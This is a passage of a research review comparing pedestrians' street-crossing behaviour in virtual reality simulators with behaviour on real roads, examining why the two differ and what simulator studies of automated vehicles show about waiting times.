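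Schwebel, Gaines and Severson (2008) compared street-crossing decisions in virtual reality and at a real road to see whether a simulator could help prevent injuries to children. Schneider and colleagues describe the correlations between the two as moderate. A positive correlation means that people who were cautious at the real road tended to be cautious in the simulator too, but not that they accepted the same gaps. If everybody waited for a gap exactly one second longer in virtual reality, the correlation would be perfect even though every value would be wrong. Feldstein (2019) later reanalysed the adults' data and found that the average accepted gap and the safety margins differed between the two environments.

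### A real automated car and its digital copy

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) used a car that steered and braked itself. It tested 18 people aged 24 to 62 at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and at a copy of it in the CARLA simulator. In the simulator, participants wore a headset and walked on a floor of 8 by 3 m. The real car had a backup driver at the wheel and a supervisor in the back, so pedestrians did not face an empty car.

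Participants waited with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 m away. They then had to take two or three steps to see past parked vehicles and plants. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, braking at either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². At those rates a car needs about 39 m or 19 m to stop, so it began braking gently almost as soon as the pedestrian turned round, but began braking hard only when it was about half as far away. In half of the trials, a light strip on the front of the car shone red, then turned green once the car had covered 30% of its braking distance. Each person therefore crossed under four conditions in each setting.

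Martín Serrano and colleagues compare the settings using percentages of "certainty", each of which is 100% minus the p-value of a one-sided test. A figure of 95% means that in 5% of experiments chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, not that the difference has a 95% probability of being real.

| In the virtual setting, compared with the real one, people … | Gentle braking, no light | Hard braking, no light | Gentle braking, light | Hard braking, light |
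|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked at the car for longer before deciding | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| looked at the car for longer while crossing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| decided to cross when the car was closer | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| felt less safe | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| found the braking more aggressive | 67.7% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 30.1% |

Without the light, people at the virtual crosswalk watched the car for longer, let it come closer and felt less safe than people at the real one. With the light on, the two settings no longer differed clearly in these respects, except that people in the headset kept looking at the car while they crossed.

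Letting the car come closer means something different here than in the other experiments. When a car keeps its speed, a pedestrian who accepts a smaller gap takes a greater risk. But the car at Alcalá was braking, so it came nearer while a pedestrian waited to be sure it would stop. Martín Serrano and colleagues therefore count the shorter distance as caution.

They also used Fisher's method to combine the tests of distance, looking time before the decision, perceived safety and perceived aggressiveness into a single figure for the evidence that people were more cautious in the virtual setting. It was 99.9% for gentle braking and 99.7% for hard braking without the light, but 72.5% and 26.4% with it. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but these describe the same 18 people at the same crossings, and someone who looks for longer before deciding will nearly always decide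 when the car is closer. The combined figures therefore overstate the evidence, although the separate results for distance point the same way.

Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that people also walked slightly more slowly in virtual reality, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 4 s around the decision to cross, when the car braked gently without a light, participants took 2.54 strides at the real crosswalk and 2.22 at the virtual one. When it braked gently with the light, they took 3.29 at the real crosswalk and 2.53 at the virtual one. When it braked hard without the light, they took 2.28 in both settings.

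When researchers use virtual reality to compare designs, the order of the effects matters more than their size. Gentle braking led people to cross when the car was further away in both settings, but the effect of the light differed between them. Under hard braking, the light made people decide earlier at the virtual crosswalk but had no significant effect at the real one. At the real crosswalk, people also crossed with more distance to spare in front of a car that braked gently without a light than in front of one that braked hard with it. In the headset, those two conditions did not differ significantly, and people felt safer with the light and hard braking. A manufacturer that relied on the virtual results might spend its money on the light, when the real results support earlier, gentler braking.

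### Pedestrians on ordinary streets

The real-world crossings in all of these experiments were staged. Angulo and colleagues instead compared virtual crossings with the behaviour of ordinary pedestrians on a real street. For *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023), they built a virtual copy of a marked crosswalk without traffic lights, between junctions on a two-lane street in Virginia. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to platoons of automated trucks, reports that the comparison covered 153 pedestrians on video and 49 participants in virtual reality.

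The median accepted gap was 8.05 s on the street and 8.20 s in the simulator. The mean crossing speed was 3.32 mph (1.48 m/s) on the street and 3.52 mph (1.57 m/s) in the simulator. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants said that movement and risk felt realistic in the simulator. This is the most favourable result for virtual reality of these comparisons, and the street is the kind that Kalatian and Farooq studied.

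*Wait or cross?* draws a less favourable conclusion from the same work. It puts the critical gap at 5.12 s on the street and 7 s in virtual reality, and describes the virtual pedestrians as more conservative because they waited longer and chose larger gaps. Spitzer and Graham report similar-sized gaps but a longer wait. The figures need not conflict. The critical gap is usually the length at which a pedestrian is as likely to cross as to wait. The median accepted gap depends both on that threshold and on which gaps the traffic offers. Suppose one person needs at least 5 s and another at least 7 s. If every gap lasts either 3 or 9 s, both will cross in a 9 s gap, so their accepted gaps will be the same. On a busier road with many 6 s gaps, only the first person would cross in those gaps.

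A threshold almost 2 s higher would be a large difference in absolute terms. The comparison does not show how much of it comes from the simulator, because the two samples consisted of different people, and only the pedestrians on video were crossing to get somewhere rather than to take part in a study.

Wiczorek and Protzak (2022), in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing*, studied people aged 65 and over, whom most of the other experiments leave out. They tested whether people check for traffic more when their walking frame detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on their upper arms. In the virtual part, 23 people walked across two urban streets, with cars in half of the trials. In the field test, 26 people followed a half-kilometre route with 13 crossings through quiet streets in Berlin.

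People turned their heads more with the device in both settings, but the difference was proportionally smaller outdoors. In virtual reality, they turned their heads 7.92 times per trial with the device and 6.51 times without it, a rise of about 22%. On the street, the figures were 0.82 and 0.76, a rise of about 8% that fell just short of statistical significance. The counts are not comparable between settings because the headset divided head direction into five sectors, while the outdoor sensor distinguished only left from right.

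Stopping at the kerb differed more between virtual reality and the street. Participants in virtual reality stopped 2.2 times on average in 18 trials with the device and 1.63 times without it. Wiczorek and Protzak call this effect significant in their closing discussion, but their test gives p = 0.07. On the street, people stopped too rarely for them to analyse, so they measured how long people took to approach the kerb instead, which the device did not change. They conclude that people behaved more safely in virtual reality than outdoors, but their experiments were not designed to test this. The simulated device always worked, while the real one missed 8% of the kerbs, and the virtual floor was flat, so nobody had to watch their feet. Even so, an engineer who had run only the virtual study would have expected more from the device than it achieved on the street.

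### Linked simulators and other recent comparisons

Conventional pedestrian simulators allow only one human participant. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* (2025) reports a validation study of linked driver and pedestrian simulators like the one at Leeds, a method that had not been validated before.

*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of signals on automated vehicles for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, cites a comparison of video, virtual reality and real vehicles with hidden drivers that found only minor differences. It justifies its own use of virtual reality partly on the grounds that the vehicles and streets were realistic and the task was familiar. These precautions are sensible, but Martín Serrano and colleagues took similar ones and still found that people behaved differently.

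### Does a virtual crossing look real?

Weng and colleagues asked users whether the experience felt real and asked outsiders whether the resulting paths looked real. Their system runs on CARLA, like the one at Alcalá.

In the first study, 62 people jaywalked across a two-way street, walked along a road beside moving vehicles and crossed at a four-way stop, then rated the experience from 1 to 7. The average was 5.6 for presence, 5.5 for the sense of control over one's body and 5.3 for similarity to real behaviour. However, the three similarity questions scored 5.0, 5.3 and 4.8, which average 5.0, not 5.3. The third asked how mentally demanding the tasks were compared with real life, so a high score on it does not mean that the experience was similar.

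The written answers are more informative. Some users said they hesitated more than they would on a street, some felt more urgency because the cars behaved erratically or because they could not see to the side, and some took more risks because a virtual car could not hurt them. The same simulator can therefore make some people more cautious and others less cautious, so the average may show little change.

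In the second study, Weng and colleagues filmed a street near their university with a drone for an hour and recorded seven jaywalkers. They turned each path into an animation with a red dot for the pedestrian and blue rectangles for the vehicles, and did the same with eight paths from the headset and two artificial paths made of straight segments. Viewers saw pairs of animations and picked the one that looked more real. The paper reports 290 respondents in the abstract and 302 in the results section. The second number fits the data, because each person judged three pairs and the results cover 906 judgments.

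When viewers compared a real path with a virtual one, they chose the virtual path as more real 36.5% of the time, according to the text of Weng and colleagues' paper. The accompanying counts give 35.5%, or about 260 of 732 pairs. The paper also reports that viewers chose virtual paths in 59% of all the pairs in which they appeared, which is impossible because it would mean 1,048 choices in 906 pairs. The totals fit if Weng and colleagues swapped the "real" and "fake" counts for the virtual paths, which would make the share 41%. Viewers chose the straight-line paths only 11% of the time.

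The survey by Weng and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their description of the virtual data as "mostly indistinguishable" from real data. Viewers picked the real path over the virtual one in nearly two thirds of the pairs, compared with the half expected if they could not tell the difference. The result also rests on only 15 paths, seven real and eight virtual, so one unusual path could shift it noticeably. The viewers may have relied on the traffic as much as on the pedestrian, because the real street had fewer vehicles and more irregular gaps between them.

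Even a perfect score of 50% would have been weaker evidence than matching behaviour. A viewer can judge whether a path is plausible, but not whether the same person would have taken it on a real street. Viewers also see one path at a time, so they can't tell whether each kind of path is as common as it should be. A pedestrian who sets off 0.4 s late looks normal as a red dot, and so does one who lets a 4 s gap go by. But if a headset makes many people refuse such gaps, it misrepresents how often pedestrians cross.

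Observers can also reject behaviour that occurs on real roads. One survey respondent marked the virtual pedestrians as fake because they crossed dangerously close to the cars and sometimes stopped in the middle of the road. Weng and colleagues reply that some real jaywalkers do this, and they built the system to record such cases. This is a fair defence of the individual paths, but it means the survey could not have shown whether the virtual pedestrians behaved like real ones.

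People can feel strongly present in a virtual scene and still cross differently than they would on a real road. Martín Serrano and colleagues' participants rated the feeling of being at a crosswalk at 4.34 out of 5, yet crossed differently from the way they had crossed the real one. Spitzer and Graham distinguish visual realism, which means looking real, from behavioural realism, which means drawing realistic responses from people. They note that a plain virtual scene can have enough behavioural realism with little visual realism.

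### Where the results agree

The direct comparisons fall into the following pattern. "Cautious" and "riskier" describe virtual behaviour relative to real behaviour.

| Study | Setting | Measure | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, headset | copy of a test track, different people | gaps accepted, time of first step | cautious: 36.0% against 47.5%, and a start about 0.4 s later |
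| Schneider and colleagues, CAVE | copy of a test track, different people | gaps accepted, safety margin | similar acceptance but riskier: 11.5% of decisions unsafe against 3.8% |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | real road and headset, same people | time-to-contact at the last safe moment | riskier: about 2 s against 2.8 s |
| Bhagavathula and colleagues | matching real and virtual environments | stated intention to cross | somewhat cautious, but apparently not statistically significant |
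| Schwebel and colleagues | real and virtual street | crossing decisions | correlated, but with different gap sizes and margins |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues | crosswalk with an automated car, and its copy | distance to the car, looking time, perceived safety | cautious without a light signal, no clear difference with one |
| Angulo and colleagues | filmed street and its copy, different people | accepted gap, walking speed, critical gap | no significant difference in the first two, cautious in the third: 7 s against 5.12 s |
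| Wiczorek and Protzak | quiet streets and different virtual streets, different people | head turns, stopping at the kerb | same effect of the device on head turns, more stopping in virtual reality |

Relative validity holds best for simple effects. People accept long gaps more often than short ones in every setting where researchers varied the gap, and they cross earlier when a car brakes gently. Relative validity is less reliable when a study compares two influences, such as braking and a light signal, or when vehicle speed is involved. Speed is the most worrying case, because Feldstein and Dyszak found that people used a different rule in a headset than on the road. This difference will not show up in a study that tests one speed, and researchers who test several may attribute an effect to the street when it comes partly from the display.

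Absolute validity fails more often. The simulators changed the share of accepted gaps, the moment of the first step, the last safe moment and probably the critical gap. Walking speed came closest to matching real-world values in Angulo and colleagues' data, but participants at Alcalá seemed to walk a little more slowly in the headset.

Some of these errors may be correctable. In Schneider and colleagues' headset, the delay before the first step stayed between 0.35 and 0.46 s across the gap sizes and speeds they modelled, so a researcher could subtract about 0.4 s and come close to the test track. In the CAVE, the delay grew from 0.32 s for short gaps at 30 km/h to 0.63 s for long gaps at 50 km/h, so no single correction would work. A correction also has to come from a comparison in the same kind of simulator with the same task. None of these experiments used the Toronto system, whose participants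 walked all the way across the street in front of cars that could brake for them, so the size of the error in its recordings is unknown.

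## Why does behaviour in virtual reality differ from behaviour on the street?

Comparisons with real roads show that people cross differently in simulators, but not why. The reason matters to anyone who wants to reuse the recordings. Better headsets will reduce the error if people hesitate because the picture is blurred, but not if they behave differently because they know the car cannot hit them. In that case the error will remain in future datasets, and researchers can only measure it and allow for it.

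### How soon a virtual car seems to arrive

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge how soon a car will arrive. One clue is how quickly the car's image grows in the eye, which psychologists call looming. A car of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W ÷ d. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about W × v ÷ d². A car that will arrive in T seconds is v × T away, so the formula becomes:

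growth rate = W ÷ (v × T²)

If two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is further away and its image grows more slowly. At 4 s from arrival, the image of a car 1.8 m wide grows by about 0.77 degrees a second at 30 km/h and 0.46 degrees a second at 50 km/h. The faster car looks less threatening, although the pedestrian has the same time to cross.

The eye does receive enough information to get the time right, because the angle divided by its growth rate equals T. The slower car fills 3.1 degrees, and 3.1 ÷ 0.77 is 4 s. Someone who uses only part of this information will accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars. How much shorter depends on the rule:

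| What the pedestrian judges by | Gap at 50 km/h that seems the same as 4 s at 30 km/h |
|---|---|
| time to arrival | 4.0 s |
| growth of the image | 3.1 s |
| distance | 2.4 s |

Tests at several speeds cannot easily distinguish the last two rules, because both predict bolder crossing in front of faster cars. Varying the width of the vehicle would distinguish them. Someone who judges by growth should need a gap of about 4.7 s in front of a lorry 2.5 m wide if 4 s is enough for the car, while someone who judges by distance should accept the same gap for both.

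*Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) models crossing decisions using looming. According to *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024), this model fitted the observed decisions better than earlier models based on the gap itself. Wang and colleagues doubt, however, that pedestrians are making a mistake when they take shorter gaps in front of faster cars. Eyes measure distance and speed imprecisely, and taking shorter gaps may be the best a person can do with such measurements. If they are right, a display that makes the measurements less precise should strengthen this effect of speed.

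Headsets make people's judgements of a car's speed less precise. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* (Postuma, de Haan and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who have lost part of their visual field, used a headset with 1,440 by 1,600 pixels per eye, the same resolution as Schneider and colleagues' headset, and a view about 90 degrees wide. That gives roughly 16 pixels per degree, whereas a sharp eye can distinguish about 60. A car 100 m away is then only about 16 pixels wide, and it grows by one or two pixels in the next second whether it is travelling at 30 or 50 km/h. Schneider and colleagues add that a faster car gives people less time to look. If a headset shows cars clearly only within 100 m, people can watch a car for 12 s at 30 km/h but only 7.2 s at 50 km/h.

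No comparison with real roads varied only the sharpness of the picture, so this explanation remains untested. *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* (Maruhn, 2022) summarises the closest thing to a test, a smartphone experiment in which sixty people judged the test-track gaps through a cardboard viewer, a much cruder device than the Versailles headset. The share of gaps they accepted fell between the shares accepted in the CAVE and with the headset. This is evidence against poor resolution as the main reason for people's general reluctance to cross. It is weaker evidence about the speed effect, because the phone users also pressed a button instead of stepping forward.

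Underestimating speed would explain why people take short gaps in front of fast cars, but participants in Bhagavathula and colleagues' experiment thought virtual cars were going faster than real ones. So did seven of the 32 people in the first of Tran and Parker's experiments. People could overestimate speed and still take short gaps in front of fast cars if they can hardly tell speeds apart in a headset. To someone who takes every car to be doing 40 km/h, a 4 s gap would seem to last 3 s when the car is doing 30 km/h and 5 s when it is doing 50 km/h. They would be too cautious with slow cars and too bold with fast ones. Schneider and colleagues' results partly fit that pattern, since gap acceptance in the simulators was closer to that on the track at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. They also warn that such agreement can arise by accident, when errors in speed and distance cancel out.

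Maruhn notes that people generally underestimate distances in virtual reality, though less so in newer headsets. For *Measuring egocentric distance perception in virtual reality*, Maruhn, Schneider and Bengler asked 30 people to judge distances of about 3 m, roughly the width of a lane, using six methods that included speaking, throwing and walking. Spoken estimates were the most accurate, which the researchers had not expected. Walking to the target and back beforehand improved estimates made by walking or by imagining a walk. A practice walk across an empty virtual street is therefore a simple remedy, and many experiments include one.

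Underestimated distance cannot fully explain the difference. If people underestimate every distance by the same proportion, they also underestimate the car's speed by that proportion, so their estimate of its time to arrival stays the same. People who judge by distance alone should step back too early if the car looks too close, but Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back too late.

### What the equipment hides

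A person looking straight across a road can see approaching cars in the corner of the eye, because people can see roughly 100 degrees to each side. If the car's path is 2.5 m ahead and the car is 33 m away, it is 86 degrees to the side. In a headset that shows 45 degrees to each side, that car is out of view until the wearer turns their head by about 41 degrees, so the wearer has to choose between watching the car and watching the far pavement. This may be one reason Martín Serrano and colleagues' participants kept looking at the virtual car as they crossed. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Iryo-Asano and colleagues (2018) in which vehicles approaching from the side seemed more dangerous in virtual reality, possibly because they appeared suddenly.

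The most common complaints are about weight and blur. In *Portobello* (2024), which describes a driving simulator that people use inside a moving car, many participants disliked the headset's bulk and narrow view. Thirteen of Tran and Parker's 57 participants mentioned blurred or low-resolution objects. Their headset weighed about 500 g and ran at 60 to 72 frames per second when a single car approached, but at only about 55 in two-way traffic, sometimes falling to 50. The headset therefore performed worst in busy streets, where judging gaps is hardest. Newer headsets will ease these problems. Tran and Parker point to a successor with about 30% more resolution and a wider view, and recommend that the software skip drawing objects hidden behind others.

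Some faults are specific to one simulator. The CAVE at Versailles did not project an image onto the floor, so a car disappeared while it was directly in front of the participant. Schneider and colleagues think that participants may sensibly have waited until they could see the car again, which would partly explain why they started late. A floor projection would remove this cause.

Sound matters too, but many simulators, including Postuma and colleagues', have none. Twelve of the 32 people in Tran and Parker's multi-vehicle experiment said that traffic noise and background sounds made the street feel real, though this doesn't show that sound affects when people cross. Singh and colleagues (2015, cited by Schneider and colleagues) found that people noticed the sounds of electric cars later in virtual reality than on a real street.

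Maruhn and Hurst tested whether a virtual body affects crossing by having 29 people cross the same street without one, with a simple one, and with one whose fingers moved. Cars came at 30 km/h, with gaps that grew from 1 to 6 s. People accepted shorter gaps when they had a body, and the moving fingers made no further difference to their crossing. A virtual body therefore brings headset users' behaviour closer to that of people on the test track, but it does not remove the difference. Schneider and colleagues' headset users had a virtual body and still refused more gaps than people on the track.

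A kerb is harder to reproduce, since most laboratories have a flat floor. Maruhn asks whether standing on a real step would produce more realistic behaviour and leaves the question open. Showing a kerb in the virtual scene seems to affect behaviour. *Wait or cross?* describes a headset experiment by Woodman and colleagues (2019) with four automated vehicles in a row. People accepted shorter gaps in a shared space without pavements or road markings than on an ordinary road, even though they felt less safe in the shared space.

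Tran and Parker put visible drivers in their human-driven cars, but a simulated driver cannot return a pedestrian's glance. The best-supported remedy so far is to link the pedestrian's simulator to one used by a human driver. In one validation study, drivers and pedestrians linked this way communicated without words much as people did in recordings from the same British city. In studies of driverless cars, the absence of a driver's face is part of what researchers want to examine.

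### Virtual cars on a real street

An ordinary headset experiment has all these faults at once, which makes it difficult to tell how much each one contributes. Maruhn, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) removed several of them together. Thirteen people stood on the test track near Munich wearing a headset that showed live video of their surroundings with virtual cars added. They could see the real road and sky and their own bodies. They did the same task that 30 other people had done there with real cars.

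The people who saw virtual cars still wanted longer gaps and set off later than those who saw real ones, so an artificial street and a missing body cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining possibilities are the headset's coarse, narrow picture and the fact that the cars were not real. The experiment cannot separate these two, and it compared a small group of 13 people with 30 others. It does suggest that more detailed buildings and trees will not make people cross as they do on a real road.

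### A car that cannot hurt anyone

Simulated traffic cannot hurt participants, and this absence of danger is the one cause of the difference in behaviour that no equipment can remove. In 1965 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland imagined an "ultimate display", a room in which a simulated bullet would be fatal, but no one wants road research to put participants in that kind of danger.

The absence of physical danger in virtual reality makes some people careless, but not everyone. Seven of Tran and Parker's participants said they were more relaxed than they would be on a street, and three reacted to virtual collisions with indifference or amusement, but eight others felt real fear or caution. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, only the track had real cars, yet people in both simulators judged their decisions to be less safe, and a collision more likely, than people on the track did.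 Most people in the simulators also rated a possible collision as at least "dangerous".

The lack of real danger in virtual reality can also make people react later. Schneider and colleagues suggest that real cars may have made people on the track more alert, and so quicker to start. If so, the lack of danger could have caused both the late starts at Versailles and the late steps back in Feldstein and Dyszak's headset experiment.

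One remedy is to penalise collisions in some other way, and some simulator guidelines recommend rewards and penalties. *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality*, by Schneider, Ratter and Bengler, tested this with 36 people who crossed a one-way street with cars at 30 km/h. Half of them played a game in which they won 15 points for each coin they collected on the far pavement, lost 40 for being hit and lost one every 5 s. Being hit therefore lost a player as many points as waiting for 200 s, so the scoring favoured patient players.

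The players still hurried. Compared with the group that played no game, they accepted gaps 0.57 s shorter on average, walked about 0.4 m/s faster and had 0.23 s less to spare when they left the car's path. Their behaviour was also further from published observations of real streets. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler suggest that the steady loss of points was more noticeable than the rare collision. The points had no value outside the game, so the experiment doesn't rule out that losing real money would work better. It does show that a penalty can make behaviour less realistic, and that people who treat virtual reality as a game may take risks they would not take on a road.

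The same experiment undermines the common argument that a strong sense of presence shows that behaviour in a simulator is realistic. During half of their crossings, participants listened to a recording of numbers and repeated each number only after hearing the next one. This task lowered their sense of presence but did not change how they crossed. The coins changed how people crossed without a statistically significant effect on presence. Maruhn and Hurst's virtual body also changed the gaps people accepted but did not change presence.

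Recent papers nevertheless rely on such ratings. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a study of signals on vehicles, calls its results reliable partly because presence averaged more than 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) uses questionnaires on presence, trust and sickness to argue that its participants behaved realistically. It reports an average sickness score of 164.5, while *Are eHMIs always helpful?* treats any score above 20 on the same questionnaire as a sign of a problematic simulator. The 164.5 is probably a calculation error, because the eye-gaze study also reports that no participant felt notable discomfort.

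### Walls, instructions and cars that ignore people

Fear of bumping into real objects can make people in a headset move more carefully. Six people in Tran and Parker's first experiment did so for this reason, even though the room was large and the headset cordless. Schneider and colleagues suspect that their own participants had the same fear. It seems to restrain people without preventing them from speeding up, since the coin collectors walked 0.4 m/s faster than the others in a space of only about 4.5 by 4.5 m.

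Besides causing fear, the real place affects how people judge distance. In *Distance Estimation in Virtual Reality*, people wore a headset in a real hallway or on a real outdoor path and saw virtual copies of these places, and their distance estimates depended on both the real place and the virtual one. The simplest remedy is a larger room or an open field. Another is to enlarge people's movements in the virtual scene. Maruhn cites evidence that people do not notice when 1 m of real walking becomes 1.22 m of virtual walking. But a person walking at 1.4 m/s then crosses the virtual road at 1.7 m/s, which spoils the data for predicting paths.

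Researchers also tell participants where to go. Weng and colleagues placed a coloured square on the far side of the road and asked people to walk to it. On a street, some people at the kerb are waiting for a bus, some change their minds and some walk on to a quieter place to cross. Such an experiment records none of these people, so a model trained only on its data would learn that everybody at the kerb eventually crosses. Tran and Parker gave people a more natural goal, a bus stop across the road, and two participants said it made the task more realistic. Participants still rarely thought of turning back once they had started.

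Being observed changes behaviour as well. Four of Tran and Parker's participants said they crossed more carefully because they knew they were in an experiment. Maruhn's smartphone study partly tests this effect, because half of its 60 participants took part at home without a supervisor. Their crossing decisions did not differ clearly from those made in the laboratory, but the sample was too small to show that the two were equivalent. When people at home refused a gap, they were more likely than those in the laboratory to say that they would have done the same in everyday life.

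Cars that follow a script confuse participants in another way. Seven of Tran and Parker's participants moved closer to the road to see whether the automated vehicle would detect them, and some waved at it. The car did not respond because its stops were programmed in advance, and many people concluded that it had failed to detect them. Programming the cars to react to pedestrians, as in the Toronto simulator, can fix this.

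### The thirtieth crossing

People in a laboratory cross the same virtual road repeatedly, and their behaviour changes as they do, whereas on a street they cross a particular road once and walk on. Maruhn and Hurst's participants accepted shorter gaps in the second and third blocks of trials than in the first. The adults in Toronto made 30 crossings each, so the average of their data probably combines cautious early crossings with later ones made after they had got used to the system.

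Practice may make people in virtual reality less hesitant without making them better at judging cars, which would make later trials riskier than early ones. *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* reports that headset users did not learn to allow for a car's acceleration when estimating its arrival time, even with feedback after every attempt.

Researchers can limit how much participants adapt by asking for fewer crossings. In the experiment behind Wang and colleagues' model, 20 people each made only 14 decisions, in random order, to limit adaptation. Without random order, an effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the traffic. Postuma and colleagues' participants always made four crossings with cars at 30 km/h and then four at 50 km/h, so any difference between the speeds also includes the effect of practice.

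People need time to get used to a headset, so in very short experiments their first crossings may be awkward for reasons unrelated to traffic. Longer sessions cause more sickness, which rose slightly with time in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, so no number of trials avoids both problems. Publishing each person's crossings in order, including the practice trials, would at least let other researchers choose which ones to use.

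### Who takes part

Most participants are young, and many are students. In Tran and Parker's experiments, 51 of 57 participants were under 35. Schneider and colleagues kept to young, healthy adults to reduce random variation. *Virtual Reality-Simulated Interaction Between Micro-Mobility Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2026) had 20 participants, all healthy students in Qatar, and only 12 produced complete data. Weng and colleagues advertised on a university campus and excluded minors and people with physical disabilities, although the shortage of data on children and disabled pedestrians was one of their reasons for building the system.

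Such samples matter more because headsets do not change everybody's behaviour in the same way. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment with similar equipment in which children aged 11 and 12 crossed more slowly and had more collisions in a headset than in a CAVE. Poor fit may explain some of this difference. Maruhn points out that many headsets are too large for children and that the lenses often cannot move close enough together for their eyes. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* also describes age differences in decisions about gaps in traffic on a virtual road. Postuma and colleagues note that older adults tend to choose shorter gaps when cars are faster, a tendency that headsets seem to strengthen.

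Cheap, portable equipment makes it easier to reach a wider range of participants. Maruhn mentions that Stadler and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 463 people in Singapore, Germany and France using a headset that needs no computer. Steed and colleagues (2016) invited headset owners to take part from home, but only 15% returned complete data, and headset owners are themselves an unusual group. Postuma and colleagues took their equipment to rehabilitation centres and tested people aged 21 to 86.

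However, a broader sample does not remove the headset's effect on behaviour. To correct for it in older people or children, researchers would need to compare the same age group in the headset and on a real road. A correction measured on healthy adults in their twenties, such as the 0.4 s delay at Versailles, may be wrong for the pedestrians who most need a car to predict their movements correctly.

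## What has virtual reality shown about pedestrians around automated vehicles, and do street observations agree?

Headsets distort how people judge any car, but studies of automated vehicles have a further problem. A computer moves every vehicle in the simulator, including those with a figure in the driver's seat, so a car is automated only because the experimenter says so. In the Toronto simulator, AVs differed from the other cars only in having an empty driver's seat, a roof sensor and, in some scenarios, staged braking, which participants could notice only if a car braked for them. Kalatian and Farooq recommend that future experiments have real people drive the human-driven cars and ask participants afterwards whether they could tell the two types apart.

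An experimenter can change what people are told, how the car looks or how it drives, and each change tests something different. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), the researchers told participants that there were automated vehicles on the road. They hid their interest in crossing behaviour by asking participants to fetch food from a restaurant opposite their virtual home, but participants still knew which cars were supposed to be unusual.

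People also react to what they expect an automated car to do. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, notes a prediction that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around autonomous vehicles and take more risks. Some teenagers in Toronto did so once they noticed that the virtual cars braked for anyone in danger, repeatedly stepping out to stop a car and stepping back until it moved off. Kalatian and Farooq expect the same on real roads, but the teenagers were responding to programmed rules, and a real automated car might creep forward or sound its horn.

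### Does automation make people wait longer?

Kalatian and Farooq studied waiting times in the 2,291 safe adult crossings from the Toronto simulator. Their main finding is that people wait longer before crossing when the traffic includes AVs, when lanes are wider and when traffic is denser.

They used a survival model, a type of statistical model that medical researchers developed to study the time until a patient dies or recovers. Here the event is the first step into the road. The model describes the hazard, which is the chance that someone who is still waiting sets off in the next instant. In the standard version, the Cox model, each condition multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor:

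h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard under baseline conditions after t seconds, each z describes the crossing or the person, and each b is estimated from the data. The hazard ratio is exp(b). If snow had a hazard ratio of 0.5, people in snow would be half as likely to set off at any moment as people in clear weather who had waited just as long.

Automation had no significant effect in this standard model. Kalatian and Farooq then replaced the sum in the formula with a neural network, which can represent effects that depend on one another. Because a network has no coefficients to read off, they used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, averaged over all combinations of the others. The average value was −0.43 for fully automated traffic and −0.54 for mixed traffic, which correspond to hazard ratios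 of about 0.65 and 0.59. The conclusion that people wait longer around AVs comes from these figures.

The recorded waits support it much less clearly:

| Comparison | Average waits | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully automated and human-driven traffic | 4.00 s and 3.78 s | 0.22 s | 0.72 |
| mixed and fully automated traffic | 4.60 s and 4.00 s | 0.60 s | 0.22 |
| lanes 2.75 m and 2.5 m wide | 4.11 s and 3.50 s | 0.60 s | 0.011 |
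| lanes 3 m and 2.5 m wide | 4.46 s and 3.50 s | 0.95 s | below 0.001 |
| high and low traffic density | 4.67 s and 3.46 s | 1.22 s | below 0.001 |

If the hazard stayed constant over time, a hazard ratio of 0.65 would raise the average wait from 3.8 s to about 5.8 s, but people in fully automated traffic waited only 4.0 s. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the figures need not match exactly, but the gap is large. The network's estimated effect of earlier virtual reality experience is also strong (0.49), although people with and without it waited almost equally long on average (3.96 s and 4.06 s).

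The network also does not predict waits well. It ranked pairs of crossings correctly by wait time 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. Kalatian and Farooq treat an effect as reliable to interpret when its average Shapley value is larger than the spread of its Shapley values across crossings. Meeting this criterion shows that the network uses the variable consistently, but not that a new group of participants would behave the same way.

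The comparison also seems to rest on very few crossings with human drivers. A 0.60 s difference in waiting time between two lane widths has a p-value of 0.011, while the same difference between mixed and fully automated traffic has a p-value of 0.22, although waits varied about as much in both cases. If these are ordinary t-tests, the second comparison must involve much smaller groups. The figures fit roughly 50 crossings in purely human-driven traffic, 90 in mixed traffic and more than 2,100 in fully automated traffic. If so, the experiment provides much evidence about how people cross among virtual AVs but little about whether they would have crossed differently among virtual human drivers.

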